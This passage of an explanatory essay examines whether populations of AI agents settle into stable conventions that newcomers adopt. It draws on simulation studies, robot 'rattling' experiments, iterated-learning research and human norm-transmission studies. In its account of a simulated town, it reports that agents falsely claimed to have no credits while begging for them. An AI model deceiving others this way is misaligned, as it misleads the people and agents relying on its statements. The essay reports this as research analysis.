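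Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins". Their main evidence is a separation score, which is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which they take to mean the regions are distinct.

The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score divides this distance by the spread of the first set, so unfortunately it cannot be below 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than 2.

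In the two dimensions along which the paper's self-play replies varied most, the variance between the models' centres was at least five times the variance within any one model. Across all 384 dimensions, it was larger than the variance within the model for only three of the eight models. The models have recognisable habits in long conversations, but their endpoints overlap considerably.

An attractor should also draw together conversations that start in different places. The endpoints for different topics were closer together than the first replies for three models, but further apart for the other five. Each topic could still have its own attractor, but testing that would require many debates on the same topic from different openings. The researchers repeated only selected settings, with three random seeds, and those runs ended in similar regions.

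No one disturbed a conversation and then checked whether it recovered. The closest test was mixed play, which paired different models. On average, the two agents' endpoints were 24 per cent closer together than in self-play, and one agent often moved more than the other. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. But the different partner stayed for the whole debate, so the disturbance was constant rather than brief. A stricter test would swap in a different model for a few turns, bring back the original partner, and check whether the conversation returned to its usual course.

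Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 report by Anthropic, which found that over 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Such a consistent ending makes an attractor more plausible, but it would also be expected if the same model follows the same path from similar beginnings.

### Five worlds with the same rules

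*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools, lasting memories and a town hall where they could vote on proposals. Agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote. The researchers ran five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and changed only the models.

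| World | Alive at the end | Crimes (assault, theft, arson) | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, after four days | Rose rapidly until the agents died | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | None |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Rose, then levelled off | The most votes, but narrow approval |

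Akkil and colleagues say the worlds converged to distinct "attractor states". They ran each set-up several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, though they don't say how many runs they did, and they publish figures for only one run of each set-up. The consistency is evidence that the outcomes were not flukes. But it doesn't show that they were attractors, because an attractor is a state that a system reaches from different starting conditions, and all the runs of a set-up began from the same ones.

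The outcomes also differ in kind. Extinction is a fixed point only in the trivial sense that dead agents cannot act. Gemini's crime total rose in a straight line, which could be a stable pattern because it means the crime rate was constant. The levelling off in the mixed world might reflect new restraint among the agents, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, but seven of the ten agents had died by the end, which would reduce crime anyway.

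The Claude world is the best candidate for a stable social order. Its agents added 32 articles to their constitution and committed no crimes, although the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. Researchers would have to disturb this order to find out whether it was an attractor. The platform can simulate a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage, but the study reports no such test. Researchers could also start the Claude agents with memories of a crime wave and see whether they returned to peace.

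The mixed world gives some evidence that the agents' behaviour depended on which other agents they lived with. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of agents' actions in the all-Grok world, but 0.4 per cent of the three Grok agents' actions in the mixed world. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that behaviour spreads: an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread in the same way. Such feedback could keep a society peaceful or violent. However, the comparison covers only three Grok agents in one published mixed run, and they may have fought less simply because they had fewer other Grok agents to fight with.

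No newcomer joined any of the five worlds, so none of them shows whether a stable pattern would survive turnover. Agents in the mixed world passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and two of them published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. In the Claude world, the ten agents keeping order on the last day were the same ten that had established it.

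## Whether systems drift towards predictable behaviour

The calculations so far start from a known rule, such as the majority force or the payoffs of a game, and work out which patterns last. Some physicists have looked for a principle that applies even when the rule is unknown, and propose that systems with a constant supply of energy tend to end up in configurations where their motion is least erratic. If this were true of AI agents, a population would shift between disorderly arrangements until it happened to reach an orderly one, which it would be slow to leave. Step 2 of the argument would then follow from a very general principle.

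### Dissipative adaptation

The idea grew out of work by the biophysicist Jeremy England, who proposed in 2013 that groups of atoms driven by an outside source of energy tend to rearrange themselves to absorb more of it and give it off as heat. This process is known as dissipative adaptation.

England's argument starts from a formula that *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) sets out as

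π[γ]/π\*[γ\*] = exp(Δ*Q*/*kT*)

Here γ is a path through a series of configurations, and γ\* is the same path in reverse, with the drive also running backwards. Δ*Q* is the heat released along γ, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant. A path that releases 5*kT* of heat is about 150 times as likely as its reverse.

Particles that absorb energy from the drive can jump over a barrier and then lose the energy as heat, which leaves them without enough to jump back. Changes like this accumulate, so the particles end up in an arrangement that looks well suited to the drive. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) stresses that nothing in the system has to copy itself for this to happen, unlike in natural selection.

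Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* describes a test in which Horowitz and England simulated a soup of 25 chemicals, with energy sources that boosted some of the reactions. The soup often settled into an ordinary equilibrium, but it reached certain rare states, which drew extremely heavily on the energy sources, four times as often as expected.

The physicist Michael Lässig called this study pioneering but thought it was too early to say whether the result generalises. Eugene Shakhnovich, who supervised England's undergraduate research, dismissed any claims about biology as "pure and shameless speculations". Sara Walker, who studies the origins of life, objected that the theory leaves out how living things process information. Her objection applies even more strongly to AI agents, since nearly everything they do is a response to information.

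The logic also has a gap because, as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* points out, the formula compares a path with its own reverse but not with other routes from the same starting point. The system may therefore rarely take a path that releases a lot of heat, even if that path is hard to undo.

The amount of heat released is also a poor guide to what kind of order appears. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) simulated tiny self-propelled particles, which formed groups of three along paths that released little heat and stripes along paths that released a lot. More heat does not mean better performance either. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) cites models of molecular motors that become less efficient when driven harder.

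### A particle in a box

England and other researchers later turned from how much energy a system gives off to how erratically it moves. The simplest example is a particle that moves at random along a line inside a closed box. Its diffusion *D*(*x*) measures how strong the random motion is at position *x*, and nothing pushes it in either direction. Under the Itô reading, the size of each step depends on the noise at the point where the step begins. The probability density *p* of finding the particle at *x* then changes according to

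∂*p*/∂*t* = ∂²[*D*(*x*)*p*(*x*)]/∂*x*²

The density stops changing when *D*(*x*)*p*(*x*) is the same everywhere, so in the long run *p*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*D*(*x*). If the box has two equal halves and *D* is a tenth as large in one as in the other, the density there is ten times as high. The particle therefore spends about 91 per cent of its time in the half with the smaller *D*, because it takes longer to wander out than to wander in, not because anything attracts it there.

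The result depends on the Itô reading, in which the size of each step depends on the noise level at the start of the step. If it depended on the noise level halfway through the step, the density would be proportional to 1/√*D*, and the particle would spend only 76 per cent of its time in the quiet half. The Itô reading suits language-model agents fairly well, because an agent's reply depends on the context that the harness assembled before the reply began.

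### Measuring rattling

In *Low rattling* (*Science*, 2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, including England, extended this idea to systems with many moving parts. They call the erratic part of a system's motion "rattling".

To measure the rattling of a configuration *q*, start the system there and let it run briefly. At various times *t*, record how far it has moved, divided by √*t* because random motion spreads in proportion to the square root of time:

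*v* = [*q*(*t*) − *q*(0)]/√*t*

Since *q* usually has several coordinates, *v* does too. The covariance matrix *C*(*q*) records how much each coordinate of *v* varies and how closely the coordinates vary together. Rattling is

*R*(*q*) = ½ ln det *C*(*q*)

and the predicted long-run probability density of the configuration is

*p*(*q*) ∝ exp[−γ*R*(*q*)]

This γ is a constant for each system and has nothing to do with the path γ above. It should be around 1 in large, complicated systems. (For the particle in the box it is 2, because *R* is then ½ ln *D* plus a constant.)

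The determinant, det *C*, measures the volume of configurations into which the system spreads. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 4. If they vary independently, the determinant is 16 and *R* is 1.39. If their correlation is 0.99, the determinant falls to 0.32 and *R* to −0.57, although each coordinate moves as much as before. With γ = 1, the coordinated configuration is about seven times as likely as the independent one under the formula. A system with low rattling can therefore move a great deal if its motion is orderly.

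The formula is an approximation. Chvykov and colleagues assume that the system is so messy that its motion is practically random, with only the strength of the randomness depending on the configuration.

### Robots that fall into step

The formula was tested on small robots, each made of three links about 5 centimetres long with motors at the two hinges. The outer links are arms that don't touch the ground, so a robot cannot travel on its own. Inside a ring, the robots push one another around as they flap their arms.

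The drive was the programmed pattern of arm movements. In one pattern, all the robots swung their arms between the same four positions in a two-second cycle. The researchers put three robots in the ring, scrambled their positions with two minutes of random flapping, and then ran the pattern for ten minutes.

The robots fell into regular collective "dances" that nobody had programmed. They usually stayed in or near one of several dances and occasionally switched to another. In a simulation of the three robots, over 99 per cent of the probability was in 0.1 per cent of the possible configurations.

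When the researchers plotted the logarithm of each configuration's probability against its rattling, the points fell roughly along a straight line, as the formula predicts. The slope was close to the theoretical one for 15 simulated robots but differed from it for three. The experiments with real robots covered only part of the line, because the robots spent so much time in the dances that data on unlikely configurations had to come from simulations.

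Changing the drive changed the dances. Two different arm patterns, A and B, led to largely separate sets of configurations. When the robots switched between the patterns at random, they settled only into configurations that were common under both. The probabilities followed

1/*p*(A+B) ∝ 1/*p*(A) + 1/*p*(B)

For example, suppose one configuration has a probability of 0.1 under both patterns, while another has 0.1 under A and 0.001 under B. The sums on the right are 20 and 1,010, so the first configuration is about 50 times as likely as the second when the patterns alternate.

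The researchers also replaced some of the programmed arm movements with random ones. This increased rattling in the orderly configurations but not in those where it was already high. As the share of random movements grew, the dances gradually dissolved, because their order had depended on the arms moving predictably. The same line still fitted the data, but no configurations with very low rattling remained for the robots to settle into.

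### When slow exits are not enough

The share of time a system spends in a configuration depends on how often it goes there as well as how long it stays. Calvert and Randall (2023), in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, make this exact for systems that jump between a finite number of states:

π(*x*) ∝ π̂(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here π(*x*) is the share of time in state *x*, π̂(*x*) is the share of visits, and *q*(*x*) is now the exit rate, so 1/*q*(*x*) is the average length of a visit. The logarithm of the exit rate corresponds to rattling. If two states get equally many visits, but visits last ten minutes in the first and one minute in the second, the first takes up 91 per cent of the time, as in the box. If the second gets 20 times as many visits as the first, the first takes up only a third of the time.

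To measure how well exit rates predict the time spent, Calvert and Randall use the correlation ρ between the logarithms of π and 1/*q*:

ρ = (1 + ρ̂*r*)/√(1 + 2ρ̂*r* + *r*²)

On a logarithmic scale, *r* is the spread in the number of visits divided by the spread in their lengths, and ρ̂ is the correlation between number and length. If *r* is below 1, ρ is positive. If the number of visits varies as much as their lengths and the two are uncorrelated, ρ is about 0.71. The correlation ρ is negative only when the system visits its long-lasting states so rarely that this outweighs the longer stays.

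This happens in a model of ants choosing between two identical paths to food. Ants switch paths at random or when another ant recruits them. A small colony mostly gathers on one path at a time, while a large one splits about evenly. The state is the number of ants on the first path, which changes fastest near an even split because many ants on each path are recruiting from the other. So the small colony spends most of its time in the states it leaves most slowly, and the large colony in those it leaves fastest. As the colony grows past about 50 ants, ρ drops abruptly from 1 to −1.

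Calvert (2026), in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, proves that the rule becomes exact in a large class of systems. These systems have very many states, and each state can change directly into a sizeable share of the others, at rates that are random apart from a factor for each starting state. The system visits all the states almost equally often, so the share of time it spends in each one depends almost entirely on how long the visits last. But Calvert notes that the correlation cannot be high in every system, and *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (2025) finds that it can depend sensitively on a system's parameters.

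### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

When agents take turns, the group's possible states are sparsely connected. In the two-letter experiment, 50 agents can hold about 10¹⁵ combinations of opinions, but a single turn can lead from one combination to only 50 others. Calvert and Randall found that the rule still worked fairly well in sparse simulated networks with independent random rates. When agents follow a majority, their rates are not independent, because they all depend on the same majority.

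The fitted formula for that experiment shows that a state can last longer per visit and still be much rarer overall. In a group of 50 agents, a majority force of 0.8 is too weak to sustain agreement. At that force, the agent whose turn it is changes its opinion half the time when the group is evenly split, but only 17 per cent of the time when the group is unanimous. Unanimity therefore lasts about three times as long per visit. Yet by the Curie-Weiss calculation, the group is evenly split about 130,000 times as often as it is unanimous.

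The 50 agents are more likely to be evenly split than unanimous because there are over 100 trillion ways to divide them evenly and only two ways for them to be unanimous. Each unanimous arrangement is still about 500 million times as likely as any particular even split. Low rattling makes an individual configuration more likely, but order prevails only if that advantage outweighs the number of disorderly alternatives, as it did for the robots.

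Memory causes a different problem because the formula assumes that a configuration has the same rattling each time the system returns to it. This assumption holds for the agents in the two-letter experiment because they remember nothing. But an agent with a memory file may respond differently the second time it sees the same choices. Researchers could count the file as part of the configuration, but if the file keeps changing, the population may never return to the same configuration. Further training of the model also changes how agents respond, even when their contexts are identical.

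Agents also plan, so their behaviour is less random than the robots' jostling. An agent may leave a quiet routine because it expects a better result elsewhere. This would be like tilting the floor of the box towards the noisy half. Chvykov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their relation, which may fail when differences in energy matter as much as differences in rattling.

Some agents may seek novelty because of their training or because a developer told them to try new approaches. These agents would quickly leave repetitive patterns. This would not necessarily contradict the formula, since a pattern that agents soon abandon has a high exit rate. But low rattling would no longer indicate the kind of regularity that could help a newcomer learn.

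The drive is also harder to identify in a population of agents. The robots' arm movements came from a program that did not respond to the other robots, whereas much of the variation in an agent's behaviour comes from other agents that are adapting to it. If we treat the whole population as one system, this mutual influence is part of the system, like the robots' collisions, and the incoming tasks are the drive. But if the agents keep learning, each configuration's rattling may change before the population has had time to settle.

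Nobody appears to have measured rattling in a population of language-model agents, or compared exit rates with the time such a population spends in each configuration. For now, applying the idea of low rattling to AI agents is an analogy. By that analogy, for instance, agents with a regular stream of tasks would develop more stable routines than agents whose tasks arrive unpredictably. This is plausible, but the robot experiment is not evidence for it.

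### How to test it

The test would be easier with agents than with robots, because researchers can save every agent's context and restart a population from exactly the same point. They could use the naming game and define a configuration in advance, for example as the contents of all the agents' memories. They would then start many short runs from a wide range of configurations, including unlikely ones, and measure how quickly the population leaves each.

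Researchers could use separate long runs to measure how often the population visits each configuration and what share of its time it spends there. If low rattling holds, the logarithm of that share should fall steadily as the logarithm of the exit rate rises. Counting visits would show whether the population spends more time in a configuration because it leaves slowly or because it returns often. For small populations with two words and short memories, researchers could calculate all this from the stored probabilities that Flint and colleagues used.

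Open-ended conversation would need the full formula for *R*, which is harder to apply. Researchers could represent each reply as a list of 384 numbers, as in the study of debates between models, but the determinant of a 384-by-384 covariance matrix is zero unless there are at least 385 observations. They would therefore have to reduce the replies to a few dimensions first. Chvykov and colleagues used seven dimensions for their three robots.

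In a further test, researchers could vary the drive by giving some populations tasks in a fixed cycle and others the same tasks in random order, then check whether rattling predicts which routines disappear. They could also replace some agents during the runs, since the robots that began a dance were the same ones that continued it.

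## Why newcomers would adopt a stable convention

An agent that joins a settled population took no part in the encounters that produced its conventions. According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, it will adopt them anyway and help to keep them going. These steps depend on five premises:

1. A settled convention takes fewer observations to learn than an unsettled one.
2. What a newcomer has learned stays true for long enough to be useful.
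3. Matching the others pays.
4. The newcomer is free to match them.
5. Each newcomer that matches strengthens the pattern.

### How many observations a newcomer needs

Suppose 93 per cent of a population uses the same one of two words, which is the majority that a majority force of 1.5 sustains. A newcomer watches three agents at random and adopts the word that at least two of them use. If *p* is the share using the more common word, the newcomer ends up with that word with probability

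*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If a newcomer observes three agents chosen at random and adopts the convention most of them use, it will pick the more common of two conventions 98.6 per cent of the time when 93 per cent of the population follows it. When only 55 per cent does, the newcomer will be right 57 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. To be right 95 per cent of the time, it would need about 65 observations if the majority were 60 per cent, and about 270 if it were 55 per cent.

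The calculation treats the observations as a random sample, but a newcomer mostly sees the agents it works with, and these may share a convention that the rest of the population doesn't follow. The newcomer will then learn this local convention, which is the one it needs as long as it keeps working with those agents.

A newcomer also needs fewer observations if it can work out the rest of the behaviour for itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested this in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, using reinforcement learning agents that practised for rewards in a simulation and then joined a group that already had a convention.

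In one game, ten agents drove around a grid. They gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. The researchers then gave agents in training a few observations of the group they were going to join. Each observation paired a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member took in it. The agents learned to maximise

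expected reward + λ Σ log π(*a*|*s*)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent in training would take the same action, the sum covers all the observations, and λ determines how much weight they get. Twenty observations, two for each member of a group, were enough for an agent to fit in with nine experienced drivers. Agents that only imitated the 20 observations, without practising for rewards, did not learn to drive well, so the observations showed agents which side to drive on, but they needed practice to learn the rest of driving.

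*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) says that the observations enlarge the convention's basin of attraction, so that practice leads agents to the convention from more starting points. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove this for a simplified kind of practice, in games where an agent has more reason to follow a convention when its partner follows it more closely.

In a second game, a speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol (20 × 19 × 18), so pairs that trained separately could not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough for new speakers, which only had to learn which symbol went with which landmark. Imitation alone failed badly for new listeners, which also had to learn to reach the landmarks, but listeners that combined imitation with practice needed relatively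 few observations.

The third game offered 1 point for collecting a plant alone and 5 points each for catching a stag together. Agents that practised with each other never learned to hunt the stag in any run. When they also had a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted, they often did. A newcomer can therefore adopt a convention that it would almost never have found by itself. (The researchers had to change the payoffs temporarily to produce the experienced hunters.)

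These results assume that the group has already settled on an equilibrium. If its members were still changing their behaviour, a few observations would not be enough to identify a convention. The agents were also small neural networks that practised at length, for up to 800,000 episodes in the driving game. Language-model agents usually join a group without that practice, though their training may have taught them how coordination games work, a possibility raised in the dispute over data leakage.

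### Stable conventions that are hard to learn

A convention can be stable without being simple. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, give English spelling as an example of an awkward, arbitrary system that has lasted. A newcomer can learn to spell "through" from one example because nearly everyone spells it the same way, but knowing that spelling is little help with "threw".

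*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews an experiment in which people learned made-up names for 27 moving pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three motions. The first participant learned from a random set of names and then named all the pictures. The second learned from only some of the first one's names, and so on down a chain of ten. By the end of one chain, the names had regular parts, such as "ne" for black, "ki" for triangle and "plo" for bouncing. A bouncing black circle was "nehoplo" and a looping blue triangle was "lakipilu".

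Suppose a population always used the same name for each picture, drawn from either the random set or the regular one. A newcomer who saw the pictures at random would need about 105 observations on average to hear all 27 random names, but only about eight to hear every part of the regular ones.

Kirby and colleagues use the term "iterated learning" for the process in which people learn a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way. Each learner sees only a limited number of examples, which creates a bottleneck. In their experiments, participants have to name pictures they haven't seen named, and they can work out the right names if the names are regular. Regular names are therefore more likely to be passed on than random ones. AI newcomers face a similar bottleneck because their contexts can hold only part of what earlier agents did.

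A convention doesn't come under this pressure if nobody new has to learn it. Kirby and colleagues also describe a game in which one person draws a concept and another guesses it. Pairs who kept playing together reduced their drawings to simple symbols that only they could read. Groups of eight who rotated partners also simplified their drawings, but outsiders could understand them more easily. Agents that have long worked only with one another may likewise have stable conventions that are hard for a newcomer to follow.

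### Conventions that change after a newcomer learns them

A newcomer may learn a convention correctly and soon find that the others have abandoned it. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), all 24 agents in a naming game were following one convention when six committed agents began to use another. The new convention had completely taken over after 162 interactions (13 or 14 per agent). This was a single run with one model. Two other models switched when 20 per cent of the agents were committed, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two never switched at any share tested.

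How much a convention's stability matters to a newcomer depends on how long the newcomer stays and whether it keeps observing. An agent that runs for an hour needs the convention to last only that long. Agents in the naming game remember only their last few encounters, so they soon notice when a word stops working. The greater danger is that an agent writes the convention in its memory file and never checks it again.

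### What a newcomer gains, and whether it can choose

In the corridor, a newcomer gained 2*p* − 1 on average by joining the majority. In the naming game, where a match is worth 150 points more than a mismatch, the gain is 150(2*p* − 1). It grows as the convention becomes more settled, from 15 points when 55 per cent of the population uses the common word to 129 points when 93 per cent does.

In other situations, agents may get no reward for matching. The agents that took over the public wiki in June 2026 had to choose usernames without guidance from the test they were taking. Yet De Marzo and colleagues found that if two in ten of the latest names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Only 6 per cent of the pieces in the agents' names had not appeared in an earlier name. Agents that tend to copy can adopt a pattern without any reward, so step 4 does not always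 need the third premise.

However, copying for its own sake can have a drawback. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained neural networks to communicate about pictures of faces and varied how much weight the training gave to imitating one another.

| Weight on imitation | Successful communication | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% |
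| 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% |

A little imitation produced most of the increase in conventionality and hardly affected how well the agents communicated. Stronger imitation made them slightly more conventional but noticeably worse at communicating.

Even when a newcomer would benefit from matching, it may not be able to. A developer may have told it to use a fixed format, or it may keep a habit from training. A convention can survive some agents like this. In the two-letter model with β = 1.5, if 5 per cent of agents always choose the minority option, the majority falls from 93 to about 84 per cent and stays there. The majority collapses once their share reaches about 9 per cent, or about 24 per cent with β = 3. The fourth premise therefore needs to be true of most newcomers, not all.

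### Whether newcomers strengthen the pattern

For agents without memory, the formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to the two-letter experiment, *P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1], shows what happens to a majority when newcomers arrive. At equilibrium, tanh(β*m*\*) equals *m*\*, so a newcomer chooses the first option with probability

*P*(*m*\*) = (1 + *m*\*)/2

This is also the share of existing agents that support the first option. With β = 1.5, *m*\* is 0.86 and both figures are 93 per cent, so the newcomer is exactly as likely to support the majority as the agent it replaces. If newcomers replaced the whole population one at a time and each chose on arrival, the majority would stay the same size, apart from random fluctuations.

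The pattern survives full turnover in this model because existing agents remember nothing and cannot see their own current opinion, so on every turn they are in the same position as newcomers. The result doesn't show what would happen if existing agents had memories and newcomers did not.

The fifth premise is only partly right. With β = 1.5, newcomers strengthen a majority of 60 per cent, but at 93 per cent they only maintain it. If support happens to reach 100 per cent, they weaken it slightly, because a few still choose the other option. Newcomers would push the majority to 100 per cent only if they always joined the larger side, like the new employee in the corridor.

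### When learners change what they learn

So far the newcomers have had no preference between the options. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) examines what happens when they do. In its model, each learner in a chain learns a language from the previous learner. Every learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each language before hearing anything. It updates these probabilities using what it hears, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner.

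Take two languages, A and B, and learners who give A a prior probability of 0.7. Speakers of A say "a" 90 per cent of the time and "b" otherwise, while speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears a single word. By Bayes' rule, a learner who hears "a" picks A with probability 0.95, and one who hears "b" picks A with probability 0.21. The chance of switching to A after learning from a speaker of B is therefore

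*q*(B→A) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.28

The chance of switching the other way, *q*(A→B), is 0.12. In the long run, the probability that a learner speaks A is

*q*(B→A)/[*q*(B→A) + *q*(A→B)] = 0.28/0.40 = 0.7

which is the prior. If the first speaker uses B, the probability that a learner speaks A is 28 per cent after one learner, 45 per cent after two and 65 per cent after five. The first speaker's language eventually has no influence at all. Griffiths and Kalish prove that such chains always converge on the prior, however much each learner hears, as long as it is possible to get from any language to any other. Hearing more only slows the process down.

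The outcome is different if learners always choose the most probable language. In this example they would choose A after hearing "a" and B after hearing "b", so the chain would spend half its time in each language. But if speakers used their language's usual word only 60 per cent of the time, one word would not be enough to outweigh the prior, and every learner would choose A, turning a moderate preference into a universal rule. Kirby and colleagues say that this exaggeration helps explain how weak biases can produce strong regularities in language, and that the prior has more effect when learners see little data.

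A newcomer may alter a convention as it adopts it, and a series of newcomers may replace the convention with one they prefer. This is especially likely in a chain where each newcomer learns from only one agent. But agents that see the whole population and follow the majority strongly enough can sustain a convention they slightly dislike.

### Human groups with changing members

In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) had people estimate aloud how far it moved, in groups where some members were confederates who gave exaggerated answers. MacNeil and Sherif describe a condition in which three confederates in a group of four said 15 or 16 inches. People in groups without confederates said about 4 inches. After each round, a new participant replaced one member, and the confederates left first.

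The estimates fell sharply towards the natural level. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that traces of the exaggerated norm remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Jacobs and Campbell thought the estimates fell partly because each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the older members, and the next newcomer learned from those.

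MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too extreme and too narrow. They repeated the experiment with two wider ranges, using two groups for each. Their groups without confederates gave average estimates of about 4 to 6 inches.

| Generation | Average, planted range 9–15 inches | Estimates in that range | Average, planted range 15–21 inches | Estimates in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
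| Last with a confederate | 11.8 | 97% | 16.9 | 79% |
| First without | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| Second | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| Fourth | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| Eighth | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

The more extreme norm collapsed sooner, and from the third or fourth generation, the groups that started with it gave estimates no higher than those of the other groups. This resembles convergence on a prior, because people evidently have some expectation of how far the light will move, and nothing in the task corrects it.

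MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary if it is far from what a group would settle on by itself. For Lewis, a convention is arbitrary because a different one would have worked as well. An experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, used procedures that were arbitrary in a sense closer to Lewis's. In groups of three, each player had to give a number, without communicating, so that the three numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. The researchers gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and explained each group's procedure to all its newcomers.

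By the fourth generation, the groups with complicated procedures had switched to easier ones. The groups with easy procedures kept them for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy. So a convention can survive turnover even when it is arbitrary in Lewis's sense, as long as newcomers have no reason to prefer an alternative.

How newcomers learn about a convention also matters. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a study by Schotter and Sopher (2003) in which successive pairs of people played a game where both wanted to make the same choice but each preferred a different one. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors kept the same convention for long periods, while those who saw only the record of earlier choices and payoffs kept fluctuating. This suggests that watching is not always enough, at least when people's interests partly conflict. In a study by Zucker (1977),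 participants in the light experiment passed on the planted norm more faithfully when their instructions emphasised that they belonged to an organisation.

Newcomers may also arrive too quickly for the older members to teach them. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" MacNeil and Sherif say that old soldiers taught this custom to the first conscripts with some success, but only a few old-timers still followed it after a year of war. They attribute the change partly to the large influx of recruits, and partly to better chances of promotion and the lack of any similar custom in civilian life.

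### Language-model agents that arrive later

No published experiment seems to have let language-model agents settle on a convention and then replaced them one at a time. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) describes a test of part of this process. A model reads a group chat whose members follow an unstated local norm, then replies to a final message, and its reply shows whether it follows the norm too. Because the chat is fixed, the test cannot show how a newcomer would affect the group.

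The wiki comes closer to a turnover experiment, though nobody designed it as one, because its text outlasted the agents that wrote it. De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 cases in which two forms competed for the same use. They compared the form each agent first used with the forms already on the page.

| Type of form | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round | 0.94 | 0.09 |
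| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

A slope of 1 would mean that newcomers chose a form exactly in proportion to its share of the page. A floor is the probability that an agent writes a form when the page shows only the other one. For example, agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the floors to the model's own habits. Their rule for the probability of writing form A is

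*P*(A) = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A in view, μ₁ is its floor and μ₂ is the floor of the other form.

If each generation copied only the one before, this would work like the chain of two languages. The long-run share of form A would be μ₁/(μ₁ + μ₂), whichever form came first. With floors of 0.2 and 0.05, for example, a form that nobody used at the start would end up with 80 per cent of uses. At the average floors in the table, any initial difference would halve in about seven generations for coined names and two for typographic habits. The real process would be slower because old text stayed on the pages.

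Newcomers readily adopted the existing forms, but the slopes suggest that they did not strengthen the majorities they found. When we plot the majority-force formula in terms of shares, its slope at an even split is β. A small majority grows only if this slope is above 1, and all three slopes on the wiki were below 1.

This evidence is observational. Agents on the same page were often working on the same task, so they might have chosen the same wording without copying it. This explains the coined names less well, because a model would be unlikely to produce them without having seen them. When the majority on the page conflicted with the majority in recent uses elsewhere, 72 per cent of the 348 first uses followed the page, but nobody recorded what the agents read.

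### Rules that newcomers rarely see in use

Newcomers can learn a convention by watching only if others apply it often enough. If a rule comes up in one encounter in 1,000, a newcomer that watches 100 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it applied. It would have to watch about 3,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

*Is social policing of unusual norm violations hard to learn?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people learn from particular cases what counts as a breach of a norm and who should punish it, so they learn little about breaches that almost never happen. Liars, for example, usually fear exposure. But if someone lies obviously and in public, there is nothing left to expose, and observers haven't practised any other response. Inventing a new punishment is riskier than joining in a familiar one, so probably nobody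 acts. The post presents this idea as tentative and offers no data.

Some research on people supports the first part. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) is about the informal rules, which vary between groups, for how to react when someone breaks a norm. If people adjust their reactions by watching others, they have few reactions to learn from when nobody has broken the norm for a long time.

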